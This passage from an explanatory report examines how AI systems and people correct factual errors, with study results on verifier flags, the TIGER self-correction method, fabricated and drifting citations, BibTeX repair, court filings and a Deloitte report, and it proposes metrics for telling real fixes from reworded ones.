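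Under deletion, every flagged claim disappears. Both *r* and *h* equal 1 if the loss of a supported claim counts as damage, and the formula reduces to:

**net gain per flag = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1**

Deletion therefore breaks even only if half of the flags are right. Here the result is −0.20, because 100 flags remove 40 unsupported claims and 60 supported ones. The fix rate is 86 percent, but the break rate is 27 percent. Deletion would still be worthwhile if an unsupported claim is considered at least one and a half times as bad as the loss of a supported one, which may well be the case for a medical summary but is less likely for a restaurant description.

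A stricter threshold for rejecting claims would have helped only a little. If the verifier had rejected only claims with less than a 10 percent chance of support, 46 percent of the claims it rejected would actually have been unsupported, and it would have caught 79 percent of all unsupported claims.

The system also edited 83.5 percent of the 176 answers in which annotators had found no errors. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these answers that it edited, and kept 74.6 percent of the text across all 176. Rewriting kept 90 percent. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the verifier's many false flags are a more likely explanation for most of them. Gao and colleagues' system edited much less often. It left 90 percent of answers to factual questions unchanged when the evidence already supported nearly everything in them.

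The two systems differ in how well they tolerate false flags because they handle flagged claims differently. In the cardiology system, 12 of the 75 correct claims stayed unchanged and another 18 were still correct after rewriting. The other system deletes every flagged claim, so it needs a more accurate verifier.

### When the check repeats the error

A verifier can also make mistakes because it has read the draft. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in image captions, in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*. One image showed a person being towed across water with no boat in view. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that accepts images and sound, wrote that the rope was attached to a boat. When it instead listed the facts in the image one by one, it said the rope led to something out of view. Boats and water often appear together in training data, and Zhao and colleagues suggest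 that a model is more likely to add the missing one when it writes flowing prose.

If the same model then writes feedback from both the image and its caption, the invented boat can influence how it reads the image, and it may accept the error instead of flagging it. In a test with 1,000 images, each missing an object that often appears in similar scenes, this kind of feedback mentioned the missing object 5 percent of the time.

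Their alternative, called TIGER, keeps the two readings apart:

1. The model lists the facts in the image before it has written a caption.
2. It writes the caption, then separately lists the claims in it.
3. Software compares the lists and gives each claim a risk score. The score rises if nothing in the image list matches the claim or if something contradicts it.
4. The model re-examines only the riskiest fifth of the claims, with the image in front of it, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

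The table shows the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image. The third column gives the result when the model made separate lists but received them as ordinary text, without risk scores.

| Model | First caption | Ordinary self-feedback | Separate lists, no scores | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
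| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The title's claim that self-correction can amplify errors holds for some models. Ordinary self-feedback made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse, left GPT-5.5 unchanged and helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rise for Qwen was only one percentage point, about the normal variation between runs. TIGER helped all four models.

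Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all of its improvement from separating the lists, while Qwen and GPT-5.5 improved most when they also received a short list of risky claims.

Restricting the edits seems to help by itself. When Qwen received all the facts it had listed from the image and rewrote the whole caption, 6.5 percent of captions still mentioned an object missing from the image, compared with 5.0 percent under TIGER. But Qwen made only one full rewrite per caption, while TIGER could make up to five rounds of repairs. With a limit of three rounds, TIGER's result was 5.5 percent, so the advantage of targeted edits may be smaller than the original 1.5-point gap.

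TIGER has the model write out the whole caption again, so it can alter claims that weren't flagged, although it is instructed to do so only where coherence requires it. A short caption leaves little room for accidental damage. The instruction would be harder to follow in a long report, given how much the research agents changed under similar instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on five disaster reports that the model wrote from news, social media posts and images. The share of statements that matched facts selected by human assessors rose from 65 to 96 percent on average, and the reports' coverage of those facts rose from 60 to 65 percent. The improvement therefore didn't come just from deleting doubtful statements, though five reports is a small sample.

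### Giving someone the power to reject a flag

TIGER's repair prompt differs from the cardiology system's in another way that probably matters. It lets the model correct a flagged claim if the image contradicts it, keep it if the image supports it, or remove it if it can't be verified. The model also has the image, so it can judge whether the flag is right. Zhao and colleagues didn't separately test the effect of allowing these responses, but allowing them addresses the weakness that let 15 correct cardiology claims become false.

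Another safeguard is to require two verifiers to agree. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected, using the same passages. GPT-5.4 also rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but only 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected by mistake. If the system had acted only on claims that both models rejected, 61 percent of its flags would have been right instead of 47 percent, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 real errors. They haven't run the full system this way. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may fail to recognize some of its own errors.

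Checking whether search methods disagree is an easier way to spot rejections that may be wrong. When the verifier rejected a distinct claim using all four methods, the claim was a real error 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when only one method led to a rejection.

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that compares a text with its source, marks unsupported words, and suggests deletions or replacements. It shows the relevant evidence, and the user accepts or rejects each suggestion. Hired annotators used it to check summaries by eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. About 95 percent of the words it marked were wrong, but it marked only about 40 percent of the wrong words. The annotators accepted 78 percent of its replacements.

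This is nearly the reverse of the RAGTruth verifier, which caught most of the unsupported claims but was usually wrong when it rejected one. However, one study counted words and the other counted claims, and the annotators may have accepted some suggestions because the tool had already marked them. Still, a tool that rarely raises false alarms suits a user who wants to act quickly, though the user has to find the errors it misses.

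In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues asked people to find errors in summaries of news articles. Participants found 62.2 percent of the wrong words unaided and 79.4 percent with the tool, so they still missed about a fifth when using it.

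## Correcting fabricated references

References are a sharp test of whether a model has removed an error, because the work that a reference names either exists or doesn't. The question also matters in practice, since fabricated references have reached court filings and published papers. But a reference to a real work can still be wrong, and different errors need different corrections:

- The work doesn't exist, like *The Khedive's Ditch* in the canal passage. The writer has to delete the reference or find a real source.
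- The work exists, but the reference gives the wrong authors, year or other details. Correcting the details is enough.
- The work exists and the details are right, but it doesn't support the claim. The writer has to change the claim or cite something else.

It isn't always obvious which of these errors a reference contains. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) studied 423 false references from real papers. Annotators traced each of 252 references to a single real work but found no unique source for the other 171. In 185 of the 252, only the author list was wrong. One gave the title of a real paper about molecules but named ten authors, seven of whom hadn't worked on it.

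Even a search of several databases can miss a real work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three databases for references written by ten models. A model with web search then rechecked 75 references that had no good match and found eight of them to be real. To allow for such misses, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a separate "unresolved" label for weak matches. They checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but they couldn't settle the other 15.

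### Links that lead nowhere

Many chatbots now cite web pages, and software can test those links automatically. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten models and research agents, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

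Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of links were dead and 3.0 to 13.3 percent were invented. Google's research agent had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent had 10.1 percent dead links but only 3.5 percent invented ones, so most of its dead links had probably worked once. Because the archive is incomplete, some links classed as invented may also have worked once.

Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a link checker and 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their links and correct their answers over several rounds. The paper's text and its results table give different final rates, so both appear here:

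| Model | Dead links without the checker | With the checker, from the text | With the checker, from the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

By either set of figures, the models removed most dead links. Some probably remained among the 10 to 20 percent of links that the checker couldn't classify, often because a site blocked automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from earlier answers in a real browser, and 11 percent were dead. If the same share applies here, roughly another 1 to 2 percent of all links were dead.

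Only Gemini wrote a complete answer and then corrected it in a separate turn. Claude and GPT-5.1 checked their links while writing, so they may have dropped some bad links before finishing a draft. The results also don't show whether the models replaced dead links or deleted them. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question with the checker, compared with 46.4 in a larger test without it. It may have deleted many, but Rao and colleagues seem to have counted links differently in the two tests.

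A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but often didn't act on the results. It repeatedly proposed links the checker had already flagged, and 48 invented links persisted, some through as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of the links didn't work.

### What a working link doesn't prove

A link can work and still lead to the wrong page. Among the 171 references that Tong and colleagues' annotators couldn't trace, 39 included an identifier from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Of those identifiers, 35 led to a real paper with a different title from the one in the reference, so a link checker would have passed them.

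Rao and colleagues suggest that their checks would catch every kind of fabricated reference described in Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), because each would have a false or broken link. The 35 working identifiers contradict this.

Finding a reference on another website doesn't prove that the paper exists either. One reference in Tong and colleagues' collection named a survey of language models that doesn't seem to exist. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the reference both with and without web search. An existing checking system, run with the same model, also accepted it and cited a web page that only repeated the title and authors.

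Some citations in the revised research reports didn't support the claims they were attached to, so even when a link leads to the right work, someone still has to read that work to check whether it supports the claim.

### Correcting details from a database

If a work exists, a program can fetch its details from a database, so the model doesn't have to remember them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. BibTeX is a format that stores each detail of a reference, such as its title, authors or year, in a separate field.

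GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were given the title and lead author of each paper and asked to write a BibTeX entry for it. All three models could search the web. They got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were fully correct. Field accuracy was 92.7 percent for highly cited papers and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tried two ways of using clibib, a program that retrieves a paper's published record:

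- In the two-step version, software fetched the record, and the model compared it with the entry it had already written. If the titles matched, the model was to use the details from the record.
- In the one-step version, the model searched the web, looked up the record and wrote an entry in one continuous process. Gemini's software didn't allow this combination of tools.

| Model | Fields right at first | After one step | After two steps | Right fields spoiled: one step | Right fields spoiled: two steps |
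|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% | not tested | 1.0% |

Across the three models, the two-step version corrected 52.3 percent of the wrong fields and spoiled 0.8 percent of the right ones. Field accuracy rose to 91.5 percent, and the share of fully correct entries to 78.3 percent. The one-step version corrected 1,277 of 2,944 wrong fields but spoiled 592 of 12,458 right ones, which canceled almost half of the repairs. The share of fully correct entries that ended up with an error could be higher than the share of right fields spoiled, because a single spoiled field makes an entry wrong.

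Rao and Callison-Burch argue that the two-step version did better because the model only had to compare two entries, without searching at the same time. This is plausible, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The two-step software looked up each paper using the web address, identifier or title in the test data, while the one-step model had to find the right paper itself. The one-step model also wrote a new entry without seeing the old one, so some of the "spoiled" fields may reflect normal variation between attempts.

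Finding the right paper seems to have mattered. The one-step version filled in 49.2 percent of missing fields but corrected only 14.9 percent of details that belonged to a different paper. GPT-5 corrected 57.1 percent of such details with two steps, compared with 15.1 percent with one. A user who has only a doubtful reference may not know which paper to look up, and so would probably get worse results than the two-step version did.

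A model can also introduce errors when it copies a record. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) avoided this by having software export the record directly from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch report that this produced fully correct entries for 82.7 percent of 104 computer science papers, compared with 28.2 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on web search.

Keeping the model from editing the reference file can also prevent new citation errors during revision. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI research system that sometimes changed this file while revising a paper, giving wrong authors and adding papers that don't exist. The developers then had it fetch references from a database and cite only entries in a verified file.

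### References that change without a flag

References may also change when nobody has questioned them. In *Citation Drift*, Seetha Ram (2025) ran 48 conversations with four Llama models, using 12 paragraphs that cited 36 real papers in total. Each model summarized a paragraph, then explained how the references supported it, rewrote the paragraph for graduate students, explained it for a 12-year-old and added three related papers. Every prompt asked for a list of references.

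Seetha Ram measured how many references survived from one turn to the next:

**stability = references in both turns ÷ references in either turn**

A score of 1 means that the two lists were identical, and 0 means that they had nothing in common.

| Model | Stability | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.481 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0 | 76.2% |
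| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 85.6% |

The stability scores may be wrong, because they don't match the paper's "drift rate", which by its formula should equal 1 minus stability. For Maverick that would be 0.519, but the paper reports 0.197. The last prompt also asked for new papers, so some change was expected.

If references change this much without a flag, then when a flagged reference disappears, that is weak evidence that the model acted on the flag, because the reference might have disappeared anyway.

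### Asking for a replacement

There seems to be no good published test of what a model without tools does when told that a reference is false and asked to replace it. Such a test would count how often the model supplied a real reference, invented another false one, deleted the reference or refused.

Rao and colleagues recount a 2023 example in which ChatGPT invented the titles of all five references it gave on a medical topic. When the researchers prompted it again, it returned the same invented titles with different years and identifiers, so the fabrication remained. This is one anecdote about a much older model.

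In a larger study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references when they fill a gap from memory. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. Fifty of the removed references were fabricated and 19 were real. They then asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference without searching the web. The models weren't told that any of the originals were fabricated, so the experiment provides a baseline for how often models invent a replacement when no error has been flagged.

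| Response | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| Real work with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Real work without a working identifier | 12.0% |
| Invented work | 55.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% |

Only 14.9 percent of the responses had a real title, a working identifier, and the correct journal, year and authors. Among the five models released in 2026, 31.8 percent of responses met this standard and 35.3 percent were fabricated.

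The models also differed in how they failed. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 52.1 percent of cases and invented a work in 10.2 percent, the lowest rate of any model. When it answered, 21.3 percent of its references were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real work with a working identifier 76.6 percent of the time, but only 19.9 percent of its responses were correct in every detail. It often got the authors wrong. When models got the authors wrong, they usually named the first author correctly and invented the coauthors.

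When the original reference was fabricated, the models rarely reproduced it and generally invented a different one, which a user could easily mistake for a correction. But the fabrications came from published papers, not the models' earlier answers, so the study doesn't show how often a model would repeat its own invention. Topaz and colleagues also didn't check whether the real works supported the passages. Explicitly flagging a reference as fabricated might lead to more refusals, or asking for a replacement might lead to fewer.

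Tong and colleagues gave a model a single false reference, without the sentence it was meant to support and without saying that it was false. The model had to decide whether the reference was correct and, if not, name the real source or report that none could be identified. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, calculated from the published percentages. A source counts as right only if its details are also correct.

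| Result | No search | Web search | CiteAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A real source exists (252 references)** | | | |
| Named the right source | 21 | 194 | 158 |
| Named a wrong source | 37 | 21 | 8 |
| Missed the error or named no source | 194 | 37 | 86 |
| **No source can be identified (171 references)** | | | |
| Rejected the reference and named no source | 33 | 53 | 158 |
| Accepted the reference or named a source | 138 | 118 | 13 |

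Without search, the model usually failed to notice the error or to offer a source. When it offered one, the source was correct in only 21 of 58 cases. Flagging the error would help the model notice it, but wouldn't supply the missing source.

Web search greatly improved the model's ability to find real sources, but the model still responded correctly to only 53 of the 171 references for which no source could be identified. CiteAnchor, Tong and colleagues' own system, did much better on these. It searches several databases, compares the title, authors and other details separately, and names a source only if exactly one work fits. This strict matching also led it to recover fewer real sources than ordinary web search.

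Separating the checks seems to help. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged everything in one step, its overall success rate fell from 74.7 to 59.3 percent. Both versions had the same database records, so this is better evidence for dividing up the task than the BibTeX comparison. But CiteAnchor also used fixed rules for clear cases, so dividing up the task may not explain the whole difference.

A model can find the right work and still keep the error. OpenResearcher, a smaller model trained for web research, offered sources for 156 of the 252 traceable references and identified the right work in 129 cases. In 70 of those, it copied the author list from the false reference, although the author list was usually the part that needed correcting.

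## Corrections in court filings, published reports and chat logs

Opponents or readers pointed out fabricated references in several court filings and one government report, and corrected versions followed. The stakes were real, and someone usually checked the second version. But lawyers and consultants were responsible for the corrections, and readers can seldom tell from public accounts whether a model helped make them.

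### A brief that lost its quotation marks

On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected brief the next day. They acknowledged that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the original and hadn't verified the citations.

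*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a July 1 order by the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, describes the correction. The lawyers removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organizations they serve. That principle doesn't appear in the case, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

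The edit made the error harder to catch. A reader can search a judgment for a quotation, but has to read and understand the judgment to tell that a paraphrase is wrong. A program that checked only whether the cited case existed would have passed both versions.

The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court again, listing the misrepresentations that remained and similar problems in another brief. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the authorities were real and supported their arguments, and accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will ruled in the plaintiffs' favor on February 2 despite the errors, but left open what to do about the brief.

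The lawyer who signed it, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). He had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense arguments, and had left a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations. In July, Will ordered him to explain why the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false principles, and whether he had read the cases himself before filing it. The court fined him $2,500 in November but didn't penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

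Will's July order attributes the correction to the lawyers and doesn't establish whether a model was involved. They could have deleted the quotation marks without one.

### Fabrications that outlasted the correction

Lawyers in a federal case in Nevada took much longer to file a correction, and it still contained fabrications. A woman was suing several brothels, represented by a local lawyer named Guinasso and by lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes at length from the order by Judge Andrew Gordon, which gives this sequence:

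1. The plaintiff's lawyers asked the court to reconsider an earlier ruling. Their motion contained AI fabrications.
2. A defendant called Bistro pointed out that some sources didn't exist, some quotations were false and some cases didn't support the claims attached to them.
3. The plaintiff's lawyers neither withdrew nor corrected the motion. They dismissed the complaints as quibbling, and their reply brief contained misquotations too.
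4. Bistro filed a notice identifying the misquotations in the reply.
5. About a month later, the plaintiff's lawyers filed amended versions of both documents. The amended motion still contained AI fabrications.

Techdirt reports that the NCOSE lawyers continued to rely on a fabricated citation, so at least one of the original fabrications seems to have remained in the amended motion. It is less clear whether the motion also contained new ones. Gordon struck the false filings and refused to reconsider the earlier ruling.

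Some of the lawyers who needed to know about the flagged errors may not have seen the objections. One of the lawyers, Hirsch, told the court that the NCOSE attorneys hadn't read Bistro's objections, although they were asked to review a draft reply that mentioned those objections. Guinasso accepted responsibility for using AI in the original work. Hirsch admitted drafting the amended filings, but her admission doesn't establish whether she used a model, copied from the faulty draft or did both.

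A flag can also cover only some of the errors. Michael Wilner, a special master (an official whom a court appoints to handle part of a case), found two inaccurate citations in a brief from the law firm K&L Gates and emailed its lawyers. They refiled the brief without those citations, but other AI-generated errors remained, the ABA Journal reports. An associate thanked Wilner for catching "the two errors" and confirmed that the lawyers had updated the citations. At least two of the cited authorities didn't exist, and several quotations were false. Wilner learned that AI was the cause only after he ordered the lawyers to explain why he shouldn't sanction them.

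The lawyers seem to have treated two examples as a complete list. Models in *RefineBench* similarly fixed the items they received feedback on and struggled with the rest. A fabricated citation is a reason to suspect every other citation from the same source, so it would have been more effective to ask the lawyers to recheck the whole brief.

In a New York appeal, the court observed that a borrower's lawyer had used more fake, AI-generated legal authorities after he was warned about them, according to Hinshaw, the law firm on the winning side. The court fined the lawyer $7,500 and the borrower $2,500.

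### New references for old claims

Correcting a false reference can leave open whether the claim it supported was ever well founded. This question was the main dispute over a 237-page report on Australia's welfare system, for which the consulting firm Deloitte charged the government A$440,000. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, pointed out that it cited academic papers that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

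The government quietly posted a revised version in early October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that the new version left out over a dozen invented references and footnotes, had a rewritten reference list and fixed typographical errors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. It disclosed in the revised report that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service for running OpenAI's models, and wrote that the updates did not affect the "substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025).

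Rudge found this unconvincing. In comments quoted in *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he said that in some places Deloitte had replaced one fake reference with five to eight others, rather than with a single real one. He took this to suggest that the original claim hadn't been based on any particular piece of evidence.

His argument is stronger as a criticism of how Deloitte wrote the report than as evidence that its claims were false. If an author has read a real paper and a model has garbled its title, the natural correction is to cite that paper properly. Several new references in its place suggest that someone searched for support after the claim was written. But the claim may still be true and have several good sources, and Deloitte might have added references to be thorough.

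Deloitte's statement that nothing of substance changed is compatible with either view. Keeping the old claims was right if the new sources support them. Otherwise, the revised report attaches real references to unsupported claims, which is harder to detect than a reference to a nonexistent paper. To find out, someone would have to compare each retained claim with its new sources. It is also unknown whether a model found those sources, because Deloitte's disclosure covered only the use of AI to help create the report.

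### What reported cases leave out

These cases are good evidence that corrections fail in several ways outside the laboratory. People have kept a falsehood while changing how it looks, fixed only the errors they were told about, and submitted corrected documents that still contained fabrications. The cases can't show how often this happens, because failed corrections are much more likely to attract attention than successful ones.

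Some successful corrections become public. After opposing lawyers told the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in a motion, the firm reviewed it thoroughly, notified the court and corrected the errors, according to Law360's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (2026). In *Williams v. Honl*, a party to an appeal asked for permission to file an amended opening brief after the other side identified several AI-generated errors in the original. Lawyers sometimes report their own errors, as in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves), a patent case in which a lawyer told the court that his use of generative AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief. In *Leiske*, by contrast, the other side's lawyers reported the errors to the court.

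Reported cases can make corrections seem to fail more often than they do. Suppose lawyers correct 1,000 faulty filings, and 900 of the corrections succeed. If reporters or judges describe half of the failures and 1 percent of the successes, the public record will contain 50 failures and nine successes. Failures will then make up 85 percent of the reported cases but only 10 percent of all corrections.

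There is also a bias in the other direction, because a correction looks successful if nobody rereads the document and finds the remaining errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look, since several courts have ordered the side that made AI errors to pay the legal fees of the side that found them. Most letters, reports and school essays have no opponent checking them. Court cases may therefore exaggerate how often corrections fail while missing failures in documents that nobody examines closely.

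It is even harder to tell from reported cases how much a model is to blame. A model may have written the original falsehood while a person made the poor correction, or the person may have pasted the complaint into a chatbot and filed what came back. Participants' explanations aren't always reliable either. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake. He didn't disclose that the errors came from an AI platform, and Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor. Separating the model's errors from the user's would require the prompts, the model's replies and every version of the document.

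### User corrections in chat logs

Logs of ordinary conversations avoid some of these problems, because they contain the model's reply, the user's complaint and the next reply, whether or not the correction worked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied when and why users give feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of chatbot conversations. They also found that the content of that feedback helped improve a model on short questions written by people, but not on longer and more complex ones.

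User feedback in chat logs doesn't always flag an error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used a model to find remarks in which users repeated or rephrased a request, pointed out a problem, or asked for clarification. A second model judged that 47.9 percent of these remarks contained something that should apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. A human reviewer checked 165 of the second model's judgments and agreed with 86.1 percent.

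Counting every remark of this kind as an error report would therefore probably give at least twice the true number. Even a relevant complaint can be mistaken, and some users who notice an error never mention it. All this makes it hard to say how often users report real errors.

The researchers took 1,000 real cases and had two models improve the criticized response, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the new version dealt with the user's complaint:

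| Model writing the new version | Complaint addressed without feedback | Complaint addressed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The feedback helped both models considerably. Gemini left 11 percent of the complaints unaddressed with the feedback, down from 30 percent without it. The published counts also imply that the feedback rarely hurt, since only about 25 of the 1,000 complaints were addressed without it but not with it. Qwen, the smaller model, still failed to address almost half of the complaints after reading them.

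These percentages are less reliable than those for the same study's planted errors. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, their agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. A remark such as "that's wrong" doesn't include the right answer, so the judge often couldn't tell whether a change had fixed anything. The experiment also didn't compare the revisions with fresh attempts at the original question. The criticized responses probably came from other, often older models, so Gemini may have improved some of them simply because it was more capable.

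The study suggests that Liu and colleagues' results were mixed because LLM judges often fail to recognize improvements that came from feedback. In 215 of the real cases, Gemini addressed the complaint only when it had the feedback, yet the judge preferred the version written with feedback just 34 percent of the time. Some of those 215 labels are probably wrong, given the weak agreement with people, so the figure may make the judge look worse than it is. The labels were much more reliable for planted errors. When a model corrected a planted error only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected version in 54.6 percent of cases for Gemini and 80.9 percent for Qwen, which supports the explanation less strongly.

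The researchers generated new responses for the experiment, so their results don't measure how often users received a proper correction in the original conversations. That would require confirming that each complaint was right and then checking the reply the user got. The user's next message isn't a reliable substitute, because someone who says nothing more about an error may have received a good correction, accepted a bad one or given up.

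## How to tell whether a fix is real

A revision can look successful because every flagged phrase has gone, while many of the errors survive in another form. Suppose an article about the Suez Canal makes 50 claims, 10 false and 40 true. A reader flags all ten false claims and a model revises the article, with these results:

| What happened | Claims | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|
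| False claim corrected | 5 | The canal opened in 1871 | The canal opened in 1869 |
| False claim deleted | 1 | *The Khedive's Ditch* is a history of the canal | No mention of the book |
| False claim weakened until defensible | 1 | Construction took six years | Construction took more than five years |
| False claim reworded but still false | 1 | Egypt nationalized the canal in 1952 | Egypt nationalized the canal in the year of its revolution |
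| False claim replaced by a new falsehood | 2 | A ship blocked the canal for ten days in 2021 | A ship blocked the canal for eight days in 2021 |
| True claim spoiled | 4 | Britain bought Egypt's shares in the canal company in 1875 | Britain bought the canal company in 1875 |
| True claim still true | 36 | The canal has no locks | The canal has no locks |

(Construction took ten years, Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956, and the ship was stuck for six days. Egypt's revolution was in 1952, and its shares were less than half of the company.)

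All ten flagged wordings are gone, but the number of errors has fallen only from ten to seven. One flagged error remains in different words, two were replaced by different errors, and four new errors appeared where the article used to be right. The fix rate is 7/10 and the break rate is 4/40.

### Is the old claim still there?

The easiest test to run is string comparison, where software searches the new version for the flagged words. It is good at finding unchanged sentences but poor at showing whether an error is gone. It would count the reworded claim about nationalization as fixed. It can also reject a good correction, such as "The canal opened in 1869, not in 1871 as some books say", because the old year still appears.

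A better test uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The main question is whether the new text entails the old claim, but asking the reverse as well helps to show what kind of change the model made:

| New text entails old claim | Old claim entails new one | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same claim in other words |
| Yes | No | The same claim with more detail |
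| No | Yes | A weaker claim |
| No | No | A correction or a new error |

Testing for entailment doesn't show whether the revised claim is true. Changing 1871 to 1869 gives the same two answers as changing it to 1867, so someone still has to check the new year. A weaker claim can also be false. "Six years" entails "less than seven years", but construction took ten years, so both claims are wrong.

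The test can also miss an error that survives revision. "In the year of its revolution" can repeat the false date of 1952, but only a reader who knows when the revolution was will recognize it. A hedged claim can be missed too. "Construction probably took six years" doesn't strictly entail that it did, so a literal test would count the old claim as removed. Masimov and colleagues told GPT-5.4 not to hedge in its first answers because a verifier can miss errors in hedged language.

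Before comparing claims, a researcher has to match the new claims to the old ones. Masimov and colleagues needed to recognize the same claim in different runs of their cardiology system. Their software never grouped claims with different numbers, and they still had to overrule it by hand seven times. That rule helps separate "ten days" from "eight days", but a researcher following a revision also needs to know that both describe the same blockage. It is safer to match claims by subject and then compare the details.

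Mulakkayala and colleagues couldn't align 1,005 of the 7,926 claims they extracted (13 percent) with the original text. In a revision, heavily reworded claims would be among the hardest to match, so leaving out the unmatched ones could hide errors that were reworded but not fixed.

A person with a good source can recognize rewordings and hedges that software misses. But human reading is slow, and people overlook errors, as they did in Krishna and colleagues' test with news summaries. Specialist knowledge also matters. In Masimov and colleagues' audit, a physician reviewed the 62 candidate errors and decided that three weren't errors by the study's definition. Knowing which version is the revision or what a verifier decided may also sway readers, so they should judge claims without knowing either.

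### Counting deletions and hedges

The score depends heavily on what counts as a fix. These four rules all describe the same revision:

| Rule | Flagged claims that count as fixed |
|---|---|
| The flagged wording is gone | 10 of 10 |
| The article no longer makes the old claim | 9 of 10 |
| The old claim is gone and no new error replaced it | 7 of 10 |
| A correct and equally specific claim replaced it | 5 of 10 |

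A model that deleted all ten flagged claims would score ten under the first three rules and zero under the last. A single score can't show how much useful information the revision lost, so an evaluation should report the numbers of corrected, deleted and weakened claims separately, along with the number of true claims the revision kept.

Deletion can make a repair system look better than it is, so it is useful to compare the system with random deletion. If software removed ten of the 50 claims at random, it would remove an average of two false claims and eight true ones. A system that chooses what to delete should do much better than that before anyone credits it with finding errors.

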